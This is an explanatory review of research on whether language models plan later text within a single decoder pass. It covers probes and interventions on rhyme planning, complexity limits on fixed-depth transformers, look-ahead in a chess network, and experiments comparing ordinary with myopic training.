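# Whether a language model can plan a complete thought in a single decoder pass

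## What one decoder pass computes and what planning inside it would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in small units called tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. A model produces one token, appends it to the text so far, and uses the longer text to produce the next. A person who begins a sentence often has some idea of where it will end. A language model might similarly plan a phrase, a sentence or the solution to a problem before any of it appears in the output. Whether it ever does is a question about the computation behind each token.

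Researchers call that computation a forward pass or, for the networks that chatbots use, a decoder pass. These networks are transformers, a 2017 design used in nearly all leading AI systems. A decoder is a transformer that predicts what comes next from what came before.

### One token, from input to output

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). GPT-J has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. These vectors go through 28 decoder blocks in a fixed order.

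Each block has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The attention step moves information between positions. At the position of "in", for example, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from their vectors. The feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately and also adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector accumulates information from block to block. The vector at one position after one block is called a hidden state.

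After block 28 the model multiplies the hidden state at "in" by another table, the unembedding, which gives a score for each of the 50,400 tokens. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. "New" comes out on top. The program that runs the model then either takes the top token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, a step known as sampling. Pal and colleagues write the whole pass as a single formula:

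G(x) = D(b₂₈(… b₂(b₁(E(x))) …))

Here E is the embedding, each b is a block, and D maps the last hidden state to the probabilities. The pass has no loop, so every token gets the same 28 blocks, whether it is easy or hard.

"Block" and "layer" mean the same thing here. *VISIT* (2023), a paper on visualising these models, describes a transformer as "a chain of blocks (layers)". People ask whether a model can plan a complete thought in one block or in one pass, but a pass involves much more computation. One block has a single attention step and a single feed-forward step, which leaves little room for one inference to build on another. Across a pass, block 11 can use what block 10 computed. If a plan takes several dependent steps to form, it has to form over the pass, even though the finished plan might be held in a single hidden state at a middle layer.

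### What one pass leaves behind for the next

After the model produces "New", it starts another pass, which takes the embedding of "New" through all 28 blocks. In each block, every position computes a query, a key and a value vector from its hidden state. Attention compares the current position's query with the key at each available position, and uses the matches to weight the values it adds together. The model stores the keys and values of earlier positions, so the pass at "New" can use what the passes at "in", "located" and the other earlier tokens computed. Researchers use the term pre-caching for work in one pass that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict later ones.

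The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* that each block can read from the store only what the same block wrote at earlier positions. Early blocks therefore get data that has had little processing but have many blocks left to work on it, while late blocks get highly processed data with few blocks left. In GPT-J, something that first appears in the hidden state after block 20 at "in" is available to blocks 21 to 28 at "New", but not to blocks 1 to 20 there, although it is already in memory.

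The only other thing that passes from one decoder pass to the next is the sampled token. It goes from the top of the network to the bottom, but it carries little information, because one choice out of 50,400 amounts to less than 16 bits, while each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A plan can therefore persist either in the stored keys and values, where later passes can read it from a certain layer upwards, or in text the model writes out.

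### Training, and reasoning on the page

Models acquire all this from next-token prediction. Training runs the model over existing text and, at every position, adjusts the parameters to give higher probability to the token that comes next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability, with no separate term for planning. It is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

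This training uses teacher forcing, which means the model always works from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. If the text is "Madison Square Garden is located in New York" and the model gives "Manhattan" the highest probability after "in", it is penalised, but the next input token is still "New". Because the whole text is known in advance, training can process all positions at once, block by block. nostalgebraist attributes the restriction on the store to this parallel processing, because if early blocks could read what late blocks computed at earlier positions, each position would have to wait for the one before it to finish.

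Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer. It started as a way of prompting, and developers now routinely train models to do it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, as *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) recounts. It matters here because, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written tokens are the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through the text at some point. For example, a model that writes "Dallas is in Texas" before naming the state's capital uses this route to send its intermediate result back to the earlier layers.

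### Four meanings of "a complete thought"

Anticipating a complete thought can mean at least four things, and a model might manage one without the others.

In its weakest sense, planning means having the next few tokens ready. The continuation of "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New York City", and Pal and colleagues looked for "York" in the hidden state the model used to produce "New". A name like this is close to a single unit spread over three tokens, so already having its later tokens ready is a modest form of planning.

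A model does more if it chooses a particular later word without yet choosing the words in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found internal activity representing "rabbit" before the model began the second line, which would end with that word.

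Holding the gist of a sentence or paragraph is another kind of planning, which doesn't require the model to have settled on any single word. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the hidden states of the prompt alone. The classifiers could predict properties of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, the choice of characters in a story and the confidence of an answer. These properties fall well short of a proposition with its subjects and relations in place, since knowing that an answer will be long, for example, leaves nearly all of its content undecided.

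The most demanding sense of planning is solving a multi-step problem before writing any of the steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence that called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". Inside the pass they found features for "Texas" (patterns of activity that stand for a recognisable concept), which promoted "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This shows that the intermediate step mattered, although a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" was also active. Because "Austin" was the very next token, the pass worked through an unwritten step without planning any later text. Solving problems silently and composing sentences in advance therefore need separate tests.

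The kind of evidence differs in each case. For the next few tokens, it comes mostly from attempts to read them out of hidden states, and for gist, it comes almost entirely from such attempts. For later words, experiments have altered the internal representation of the word, with results that vary between models. For multi-step solutions, there are a few traced examples, such as the Dallas one, and many tests of how often models answer correctly without writing out their working.

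### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A probe is a small model trained to read information out of a hidden state. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used the simplest kind, which multiplies the hidden state by a table of learned weights, adds a constant for each token, and applies softmax to get a probability for every candidate rhyme word. They trained these probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others.

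A probe that does well shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden state, and researchers guard against this by checking how well the same probe does on scrambled labels. Information that is in the hidden state may also go unused, because attention moves a good deal of information from position to position and later steps don't use all of it. For example, the hidden state at a line break may contain the sound of the rhyme merely because attention there put a lot of weight on the last word of the line.

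Predictable output can also be mistaken for planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task doesn't require a plan.

An intervention tests whether the model uses a hidden state or feature. The experimenter changes it while the model is running and observes whether the output changes. Activation patching replaces it with one from a run on a different prompt, steering adds a vector that pushes the model towards a concept, and ablation sets a feature to zero.

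Ma and Rui tried both methods at the line break between the two lines of a couplet. They tested the largest models they had from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, and the two methods agreed in only one of the three models. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state there with one from a couplet on another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the best layer, the second line switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples, though that figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the same replacement did almost nothing, while replacing the hidden state at the first line's rhyme word worked well. This suggests that those two models choose the rhyme using the hidden state at the rhyme word, even though the rhyme can also be read at the line break.

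Interventions also have weaknesses. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing a component or adding noise can push a model into states it would never otherwise enter, and that other components sometimes compensate for the damage. A changed output is therefore good evidence that the model uses a representation, provided the text stays sensible, but the model may still use a representation when disrupting it leaves the output unchanged.

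### Forward and backward planning

Latent planning means holding a representation of output not yet written that helps to cause both that output and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen require both conditions in their study of the Qwen-3 models. In forward planning, the representation causes the planned word to appear at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the representation causes the model to produce a context into which the planned word fits.

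Hanna and Ameisen's main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues "an accountant". The model has to choose the article first. "A" is far more common in English, and "an" is right only because of the word after it. Suppose a representation of "accountant" is already active at "is". If it raises the probability of "an", that is backward planning, and suppressing the representation should make "an" less likely. If it also leads to "accountant" one token later, that is forward planning. Ordinary training may do little to encourage such planning because, as Hanna and Ameisen note, a model that fails to predict "an" under teacher forcing is still given it as input at the next position.

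Forward planning can occur without backward planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may well represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. But the word in between is "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital. The model has worked backwards from "Austin" only if its representation of "Austin" helps to produce the "is".

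Other papers define planning a little differently. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating a representation that encodes properties of a later word, and backward planning as using that representation to generate the words leading up to it. Planning is implicit when the representation stays in the hidden states and explicit when the model writes it out, as in a chain of thought. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which the model selects the rhyme word only when it reaches the end of the line. It counts a feature as planning only if the feature points to one specific future token and suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the future token from the text.

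Whether a model is found to plan can depend on the definition of planning. Maar and colleagues steer models towards a family of rhymes, such as words in "-ight", and report implicit planning in models with one billion parameters or more. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. The model completed the rhyme with "a crunchy habit", but they found no feature that met their conditions. A model could pass Maar and colleagues' looser test by carrying forward a sound without representing a particular word.

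## The argument that a whole thought may not fit in one pass

The case against planning a complete thought in one pass starts from the fact that a pass has no loop. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A decoder pass runs through a fixed number of layers.
2. Each layer does a bounded amount of serial work, meaning work in which one result has to be ready before the next can start.
3. A thought whose parts depend on one another needs serial work, and longer chains of dependence need more of it.
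4. Beyond some level of complexity, then, a model can't complete the thought in one pass.

The conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't establish how complex a thought has to be before it no longer fits in one pass. "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" has a short chain of dependence, while a mathematical proof can have a very long one. A separate worry, that a single hidden state may be too small to hold a whole sentence, is easier to settle.

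### How much text one vector can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify (the base-2 logarithm of 128,000), so a twenty-token sentence takes about 340 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, enough in principle for more than 3,800 tokens, or over 190 such sentences. A real network can't use every bit, since the same vector also has to carry information for predicting the next token, but the margin is wide.

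Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of this capacity a model can use. They froze the model's parameters, put one vector in front of a text, and adjusted that vector until the model could predict the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with vectors of 4,096 numbers, reproduced texts of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. For random words, where knowledge of English helps little, it still reproduced 792 tokens.

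The 99% was measured with teacher forcing, so a mistake at one token did not affect the next. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and also had the model generate freely from its own output, where accuracy at 1,568 tokens averaged 40%. The few mistakes tend to fall on the first two tokens, and they make everything after them go wrong. But when they required perfect recall and lengthened the text one token at a time, Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, so the capacity is real but somewhat smaller than the headline figure.

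In these experiments the model generates the text from the vector over many passes, one per token. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, generated the whole text in a single parallel pass. Their input was one copy of a learned vector followed by as many copies of a second learned vector as the text required. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens this way, again at 99% accuracy. When the input repeated a single learned vector, a smaller Llama model failed even on texts of two tokens.

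"One pass" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere, because the layers run at hundreds of positions in parallel and each position produces its own token. The result still shows that a model doesn't have to generate the tokens of a text one after another once something has determined the content.

### Finding a vector and computing one

None of this shows that a model can plan 1,568 tokens, or even twenty. Mezentsev and Oseledets already had each text and found their vectors by adjusting them in up to 5,000 steps, comparing the model's output with the text each time. A model that plans a sentence has to produce a suitable vector in one pass, from the prompt alone.

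Mezentsev and Oseledets raise this problem. They write that, in the worst case, the vectors simply encode the tokens, and the text was composed entirely during the search. Alternatively, the vectors may act like a compressed prompt from which the model composes the text. Their evidence is mixed. Random words were harder to store than natural text, and the vectors for two continuations of the same passage were closer together than the similarity of the two texts would explain. But text generated by the model itself was no easier to store than natural text from other sources.

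Trained encoders, which read a text and produce the vectors directly, are a better guide to what networks can compute. According to Kuratov and colleagues, they typically compress no more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss. That is enough for a phrase, but compressing a phrase the encoder has just read is easier than composing one.

Tarasov and colleagues found further signs that the vectors from a search are unlike anything a model would produce by itself. They let the vectors for 50 texts vary only in a shared set of 256 directions, and SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, recovered 742 tokens per text on average. With the same directions and 50 new texts, the average fell to about 9. The vectors also disrupt a model's other work, which Tarasov and colleagues call "brittle steering". On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped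 from 62% to 41% (guessing gives 25%) when they put such a vector in front of the original text.

Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, tried to give the first of the two vectors an ordinary meaning by pulling it towards a sentence embedding, which is another model's vector summary of a text. A strong pull made the reconstruction much worse, and a weak one left the vector unrelated to the embedding. Requiring only that similar texts get similar vectors did not harm the reconstruction. They leave it to future work to build a network that predicts the vectors from context, and Tarasov and colleagues list a good one-pass compressor as an open problem.

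So a sentence-long plan would fit in a hidden state. The harder problem is to compute it in the layers available.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Some long tasks need very little serial work. Suppose a model is given a list of 64 left and right turns of a dial and must work out where the dial ends up. The order of the turns doesn't affect the result, so a layer can add them all at once. Serial work becomes necessary when order matters and each step acts on the result of the previous one.

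Complexity theorists have a precise version of this distinction. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of a fixed depth, where each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from the earlier result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, this rules out some quite simple problems, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

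The limit holds regardless of how the model was trained. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the limit from perfect solutions to average accuracy. It shows that on some tasks, a model that answers in one pass does no better than guessing once the input is long enough.

The qualification "long enough" matters because these theorems take a fixed model and let the input grow without limit. They don't rule out that the same model solves every case up to some length, and a thought in ordinary text has a limited length. The practical question is how many dependent steps fit into, say, 32 layers.

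### Sixty-four shuffles of five cups

Suppose a prompt lists 64 shuffles of five cups in order, and the model has to give the cups' final arrangement. If each layer carries out one shuffle, this takes 64 layers, more than twice as many as GPT-J has.

But two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single rearrangement, which a network can compute without the cups' earlier positions. In the first layer, every position can combine its own shuffle with the one before it, so its result covers two shuffles. In the second layer, it combines that result with the one from two positions back, which covers four. The number keeps doubling with each layer and reaches 64 after the sixth, when the last position holds the combined effect of the whole list. The network needs six layers instead of 64 because all the positions work in parallel.

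Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can do this kind of task, though their construction needs more layers. It uses four layers for each doubling of the number of shuffles, plus five more, or 29 layers for 64 shuffles. They estimate that 32 layers are enough for about 107 steps of a similar task, and 80 layers for about 440,000.

They give a similar construction for finding routes. The network first records which pairs of points have a direct link, then which have a route of at most two links, then four, and so on. Each doubling takes two layers, so 32 layers suffice for 128 points. But the construction needs an extra position for every combination of three points, over two million for 128 points, and some of its attention reads in both directions, which a decoder can't do.

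A fixed number of layers limits how much a model can infer in one pass, but that limit can grow exponentially with depth. Counting one inference per layer may therefore badly underestimate it.

### What written steps and extra layers add

A model that writes out its reasoning can solve the cup problem by doing one easy step per pass. It writes the arrangement after the first shuffle, reads it back, applies the second shuffle, and so on for 64 tokens.

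Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that the gain from written steps depends on how many there are. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight at most, and they reported in 2025 that such models stay within TC⁰. Intuitively, a chain that short has few enough possible wordings for a shallow circuit to check them all in parallel. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can track the state of any finite-state machine, which includes the five cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, the usual formal standard for a feasible problem.

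With no limit on the number of steps, a decoder can imitate any computer program. The lecture notes *Transformers with intermediate steps* (2024) prove this by showing how a decoder can simulate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The decoder uses the text it generates as memory in place of the tape. At each step, it writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To look up what is on some part of the tape, the decoder uses attention to find the most recent step at which the machine was there.

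Extra layers are a more efficient way to add serial work. In Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 constructions, the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, and a model can get these layers by running the same ones repeatedly (recurrent depth). Some problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, probably remain out of reach even then. Widening the vectors helps much less, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

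### Solutions that exist and solutions that training finds

A proof that some setting of the parameters solves a problem doesn't show that training will find that setting, but training does rather well on the cups problem. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of shuffles, each shuffle being one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The model had to give the current arrangement after every shuffle. It needed about 4.8 more layers each time the sequence length doubled, and the fitted line gives about 13 layers for 64 shuffles. Doubling the width of the vectors let the model handle only about seven more shuffles.

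He and colleagues trained smaller transformers on the same problem, again giving them the right answer at every position. Two layers tracked about 8 shuffles, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110. Both sets of networks had learned a much better method than tracking one shuffle per layer.

Other results by He and colleagues are less encouraging. They also tried a different set of 60 operations, called A₄ × Z₅, for which a shallow solution exists at any length. On sequences of 128 operations, four-layer networks that answered without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right. A network would get the same score by computing the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and guessing the rest. In another test, they trained four-layer networks to write down only some of the intermediate arrangements, so each pass had to cover several shuffles. None of these networks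 did better than chance, although networks of the same depth had tracked 30 shuffles when training gave them the answer at every position.

Large language models did worst of all. He and colleagues described the original problem in words to Qwen3 models, open models from Alibaba with at least 36 layers. An object starts in one of 60 orientations and goes through a series of rotations, and the prompt explains what each rotation does. With only four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time if it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3% for any number of rotations, where guessing gives 1.7%. The test is harder than the one for the small networks, since the model has to look up each rotation in the prompt. Still, these models in theory have more than enough layers for four steps, so depth alone can't explain the failure. They had never had to learn this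 procedure, and experiments on path-finding have measured how few steps models learn when training doesn't show them the intermediate ones.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

There is at least one good example of a network that learned to look ahead within a single pass without being designed to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network at the time. The full engine searches through possible games, but they removed the search and kept only the network that suggests moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Given a board, this network assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass, and it plays well enough this way for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

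They wanted positions in which a player has to think ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. In each puzzle, the winning line has at least three moves: Leela's, the opponent's reply, and Leela's next. They asked whether the network represents that third move while it is choosing the first.

Leela has one position for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could look for the third move at the square where the piece would land. They used activation patching, replacing the hidden state at one square at a time with the one from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square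 and the square they had altered, cut the log odds by only 0.55.

They also found that one attention head in layer 12 (one of several attention operations that run in parallel within the layer) often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the connection between these squares to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third move from the hidden states with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

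This is strong evidence, since the probe and the interventions support the same conclusion. In later work, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies widely between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned priors can override its look-ahead, so a network may find a good line and still play a different move.

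Leela is a favourable case. Looking ahead helps more in chess than in most tasks, and Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that require it. The network receives the whole board as input, and its attention runs in both directions. Information about each future move can be stored at a fixed square, whereas the next sentence of a text has no such place. Leela does show that 15 layers can be enough for a few dependent steps, and that training on single moves can produce a network that takes later moves into account.

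### Can a single pass pursue a goal?

*Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a forum dialogue between the users habryka and dxu, discusses the same issue in language models. In it, habryka says that most kinds of search are recurrent and that transformers don't seem recurrent in the relevant way. It is much easier to imagine a search that unfolds over a whole written answer than one inside a single pass.

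habryka's main point is about training, though. Language models are "1-token reasoners", on this view, because they learn from next-token prediction with teacher forcing. A model therefore gets no credit for writing a token that is a little less likely in itself but makes the rest of the answer come out better, such as a reminder of the problem it is solving. An "n-token reasoner" would get its score for a whole sequence that it had written itself, and would learn to set up its later tokens. habryka grants that reinforcement learning does this, but at the time it was a tiny part of training.

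dxu answers with AlphaZero, the chess and Go program on which Leela is modelled. A pass through its network gives probabilities for the next move only, yet the network learned by imitating the results of a search, so dxu expects its internal computation to look past that move. Human text likewise comes from people who think ahead, and a model that predicts it well enough might have to do some of the same thinking. The findings on Leela support dxu about AlphaZero's close relative. They leave open how far the comparison carries over, because AlphaZero learned from the results of the search itself, and text often records only the end product of someone's thinking.

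habryka and dxu are closer than they first seem. habryka thinks a single pass could do any task that people can do, although "it might have to be a really really long forward pass". dxu accepts that something in training has to encourage a model to search, and points out that a human brain can't do much in half a second either. People reason at length because they can return to a thought repeatedly.

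Some commenters object that training does connect distant tokens, because the correction for a wrong prediction flows back into the computation at the earlier positions it drew on. Training can therefore encourage a model to prepare information for later tokens (pre-caching), and a plan can build up over many positions. habryka accepted this and corrected the dialogue, but kept the narrower claim that, in ordinary training, a model never learns from how its own choice of token affects what follows.

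The commenters' reply weakens the original argument but doesn't refute it. If a plan can form over a hundred positions, a model has far more computation available than one pass at one position provides. It can work out the characters, the facts and the likely direction of an answer while it is still reading the prompt. But the extra positions only let it do more things in parallel, as with the cups. The number of layers still limits how many dependent steps it can chain together, unless it writes some of them down.

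## Whether ordinary training prepares a model for later tokens

Training can teach a model to prepare for later tokens, because corrections for errors on those tokens flow back through attention to earlier positions, as discussed in connection with habryka and dxu's dialogue. Some critics nevertheless conclude that next-token prediction makes deliberation across tokens nearly impossible. To measure how much ordinary training prepares a model for later tokens, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared ordinary models with models trained without those corrections.

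### How a later token changes earlier computation

Write ℓⱼ for the penalty at position j, so that the loss for a text of n positions is the sum of ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. A model uses the same parameters at every position, but it helps to imagine a separate copy at each. Let ∇ᵢℓⱼ be the gradient of ℓⱼ with respect to the copy at position i, meaning the direction in which changing that copy raises the penalty fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way. Attention only reads backwards, so ℓⱼ depends only on the copies at positions up to j, and the total gradient is

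∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, over all pairs with i ≤ j

With three positions, there are six terms. The terms for pairs (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) improve each position's own prediction. The terms for (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3) change the computation at an earlier position to improve a later prediction.

In "Madison Square Garden is located in New York", the model has to predict "New" at the position of "in". One term of the gradient for that prediction adjusts the computation at "Garden", so the model can learn to look up the city there, before it has to name it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) makes the same point with the Eiffel Tower. Earlier interpretability experiments found that models recall facts about a noun as soon as it appears, even when the next token is almost certainly "is".

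Wu and colleagues measured the part of the gradient from each position's own prediction and the part from later predictions in saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The first part was consistently larger, although it has far fewer terms. A text of 64 positions has 64 terms for the positions' own predictions and 2,016 for later ones.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and myopic training

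A probe that finds "New York" in the hidden state at "Garden" can't distinguish between two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model retrieves the city there for use at a later position, even though it doesn't help predict the next word, "is". Under the alternative, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the result happens to be useful at later positions too. For example, recognising the phrase as the name of an arena helps predict whatever word comes next, and it also provides much of what is needed to identify the city.

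Myopic training can separate pre-caching, in which a model computes something at one position because it will help at later ones, from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that also happen to help later. It removes the gradient terms through which the loss at a later position would change the computation at an earlier one. A later position can still read the hidden states at earlier positions and learn which parts to use, but earlier positions aren't trained to compute anything for its benefit. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute whatever a myopic model gets from earlier positions to breadcrumbs. The myopia gap is the best myopic model's loss minus the best ordinary model's loss, and it measures how much pre-caching reduces the loss.

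They also prove that gradient descent without the deleted terms reaches a myopic solution, in which the parameters are the best possible for the current predictions, given the hidden states that the same parameters computed earlier. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so it supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it reaches such a solution in a real network.

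### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task that is very hard without it. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and the result of a biased coin toss. With probability p, the coin tells it to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

and otherwise it only has to output xₙ. The sine of 10xₙ is therefore useless at position n but may be needed at any of the next ten positions.

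A two-layer model can compute sin(10xₙ) in its first layer at every position, then collect and add ten of these values in its second. If it doesn't compute the sines in advance, its second layer has to fetch ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in a single feed-forward step. The table gives the loss divided by p, which is 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

| p | Share of sines that no later position needs | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
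|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic models do little better than always answering zero. The ordinary models do far better, even at p = 0.01, where nine out of ten of the sines they compute are never used.

Linear probes support this account. Before the first layer, the hidden state at position n contains xₙ but not sin(10xₙ). After the first layer, a probe can recover sin(10xₙ) but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it can recover the earlier ones too, and they share a single direction in the hidden state, as they would if the model had added them up. A linear probe can't compute sin(10xₙ) from xₙ, because the two have almost no linear relationship.

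Multiplication is a less artificial example. Wu and colleagues trained models of GPT-2's smallest size (124 million parameters) on products of numbers with up to eight digits. On four-digit by eight-digit products, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic one 26%. In a variant with numbers of up to five digits, they padded each number with zeros to five or ten digits. These zeros are easy to predict, which leaves those passes free for other work. With longer padding, the ordinary model improved to 99% on the largest products, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. Part of that fall may come from the longer input, which makes it harder for the model to attend to the right digits.

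### Ordinary text

The effect was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million passages from the reading-comprehension dataset MS MARCO, each cut to 64 tokens.

| Model | What it gets from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hidden states that training also shapes for later use | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Hidden states that training shapes only for their own next token | 3.40 |
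| Locally myopic | Hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access | Nothing | 5.33 |

The difference between the ordinary and myopic models, called the myopia gap, is 0.12, which means the ordinary model gives the correct token about 13% more probability on average. Comparison with the model that has no access to earlier positions shows how much a model can gain from them, and the myopic model gets about 94% of that gain from breadcrumbs alone. On longer texts from books, the myopic model was slightly ahead at the very start of a sequence but soon fell behind, as expected if it lacked prepared information.

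The locally myopic model tests how much next-token accuracy an ordinary model gives up to prepare for later tokens. It reads hidden states computed by a separate, ordinary model, so its own computation at one position never affects another and can all go toward predicting the next token. This improved the loss by only 0.02, so the ordinary model gives up very little. Wu and colleagues take this as further support for breadcrumbs. It could also mean that the ordinary model does prepare for later tokens, but that doing so barely reduces its next-token accuracy. In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld argues that predictions at different distances compete only when the model is short of capacity, and on easy tokens a model may have capacity to spare.

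Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and from 70 million upwards the gap grew with each step in size. janus had reported the same trend a year earlier from informal experiments at the company Conjecture, with four ordinary and four myopic models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopia reduced performance minimally in the smallest model and more as size increased, but janus gives no figures and warns against treating the runs as strong evidence. Hanna and Ameisen, using quite different methods, also found more planning in larger Qwen-3 models.

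However, the Pythia result has a weakness. Wu and colleagues had too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from models that had already gone through ordinary training. Models in the myopic runs therefore had to adapt to a new training rule, while those in the ordinary runs did not, and larger models may have had more to relearn.

The study also used 64-token sequences throughout, a few sentences at most, so it couldn't measure any benefit from preparing for the next paragraph. And 2.8 billion parameters is small by present standards, so if the trend continues, the GPT-2 figure is a poor guide to today's leading models.

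### Features that spread from other positions

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) extend the analysis to individual features and add a third explanation to the original two, which they call circuit sharing. Because a model uses the same parameters at every position, a feature that helps predict the next token at some positions will also appear at positions where it doesn't. Circuit sharing persists under myopic training, so some of the features that Wu and colleagues count as breadcrumbs may not help predict the next token at the positions where they are computed.

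Rofin and colleagues tested this on a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares on a board don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes could still read the contents of these squares from the hidden states, though less reliably than for squares that do matter. The researchers split up the gradient at every training step and traced the information about the irrelevant squares to both pre-caching and circuit sharing, with sharing contributing more. The immediate prediction's contribution was indistinguishable from zero.

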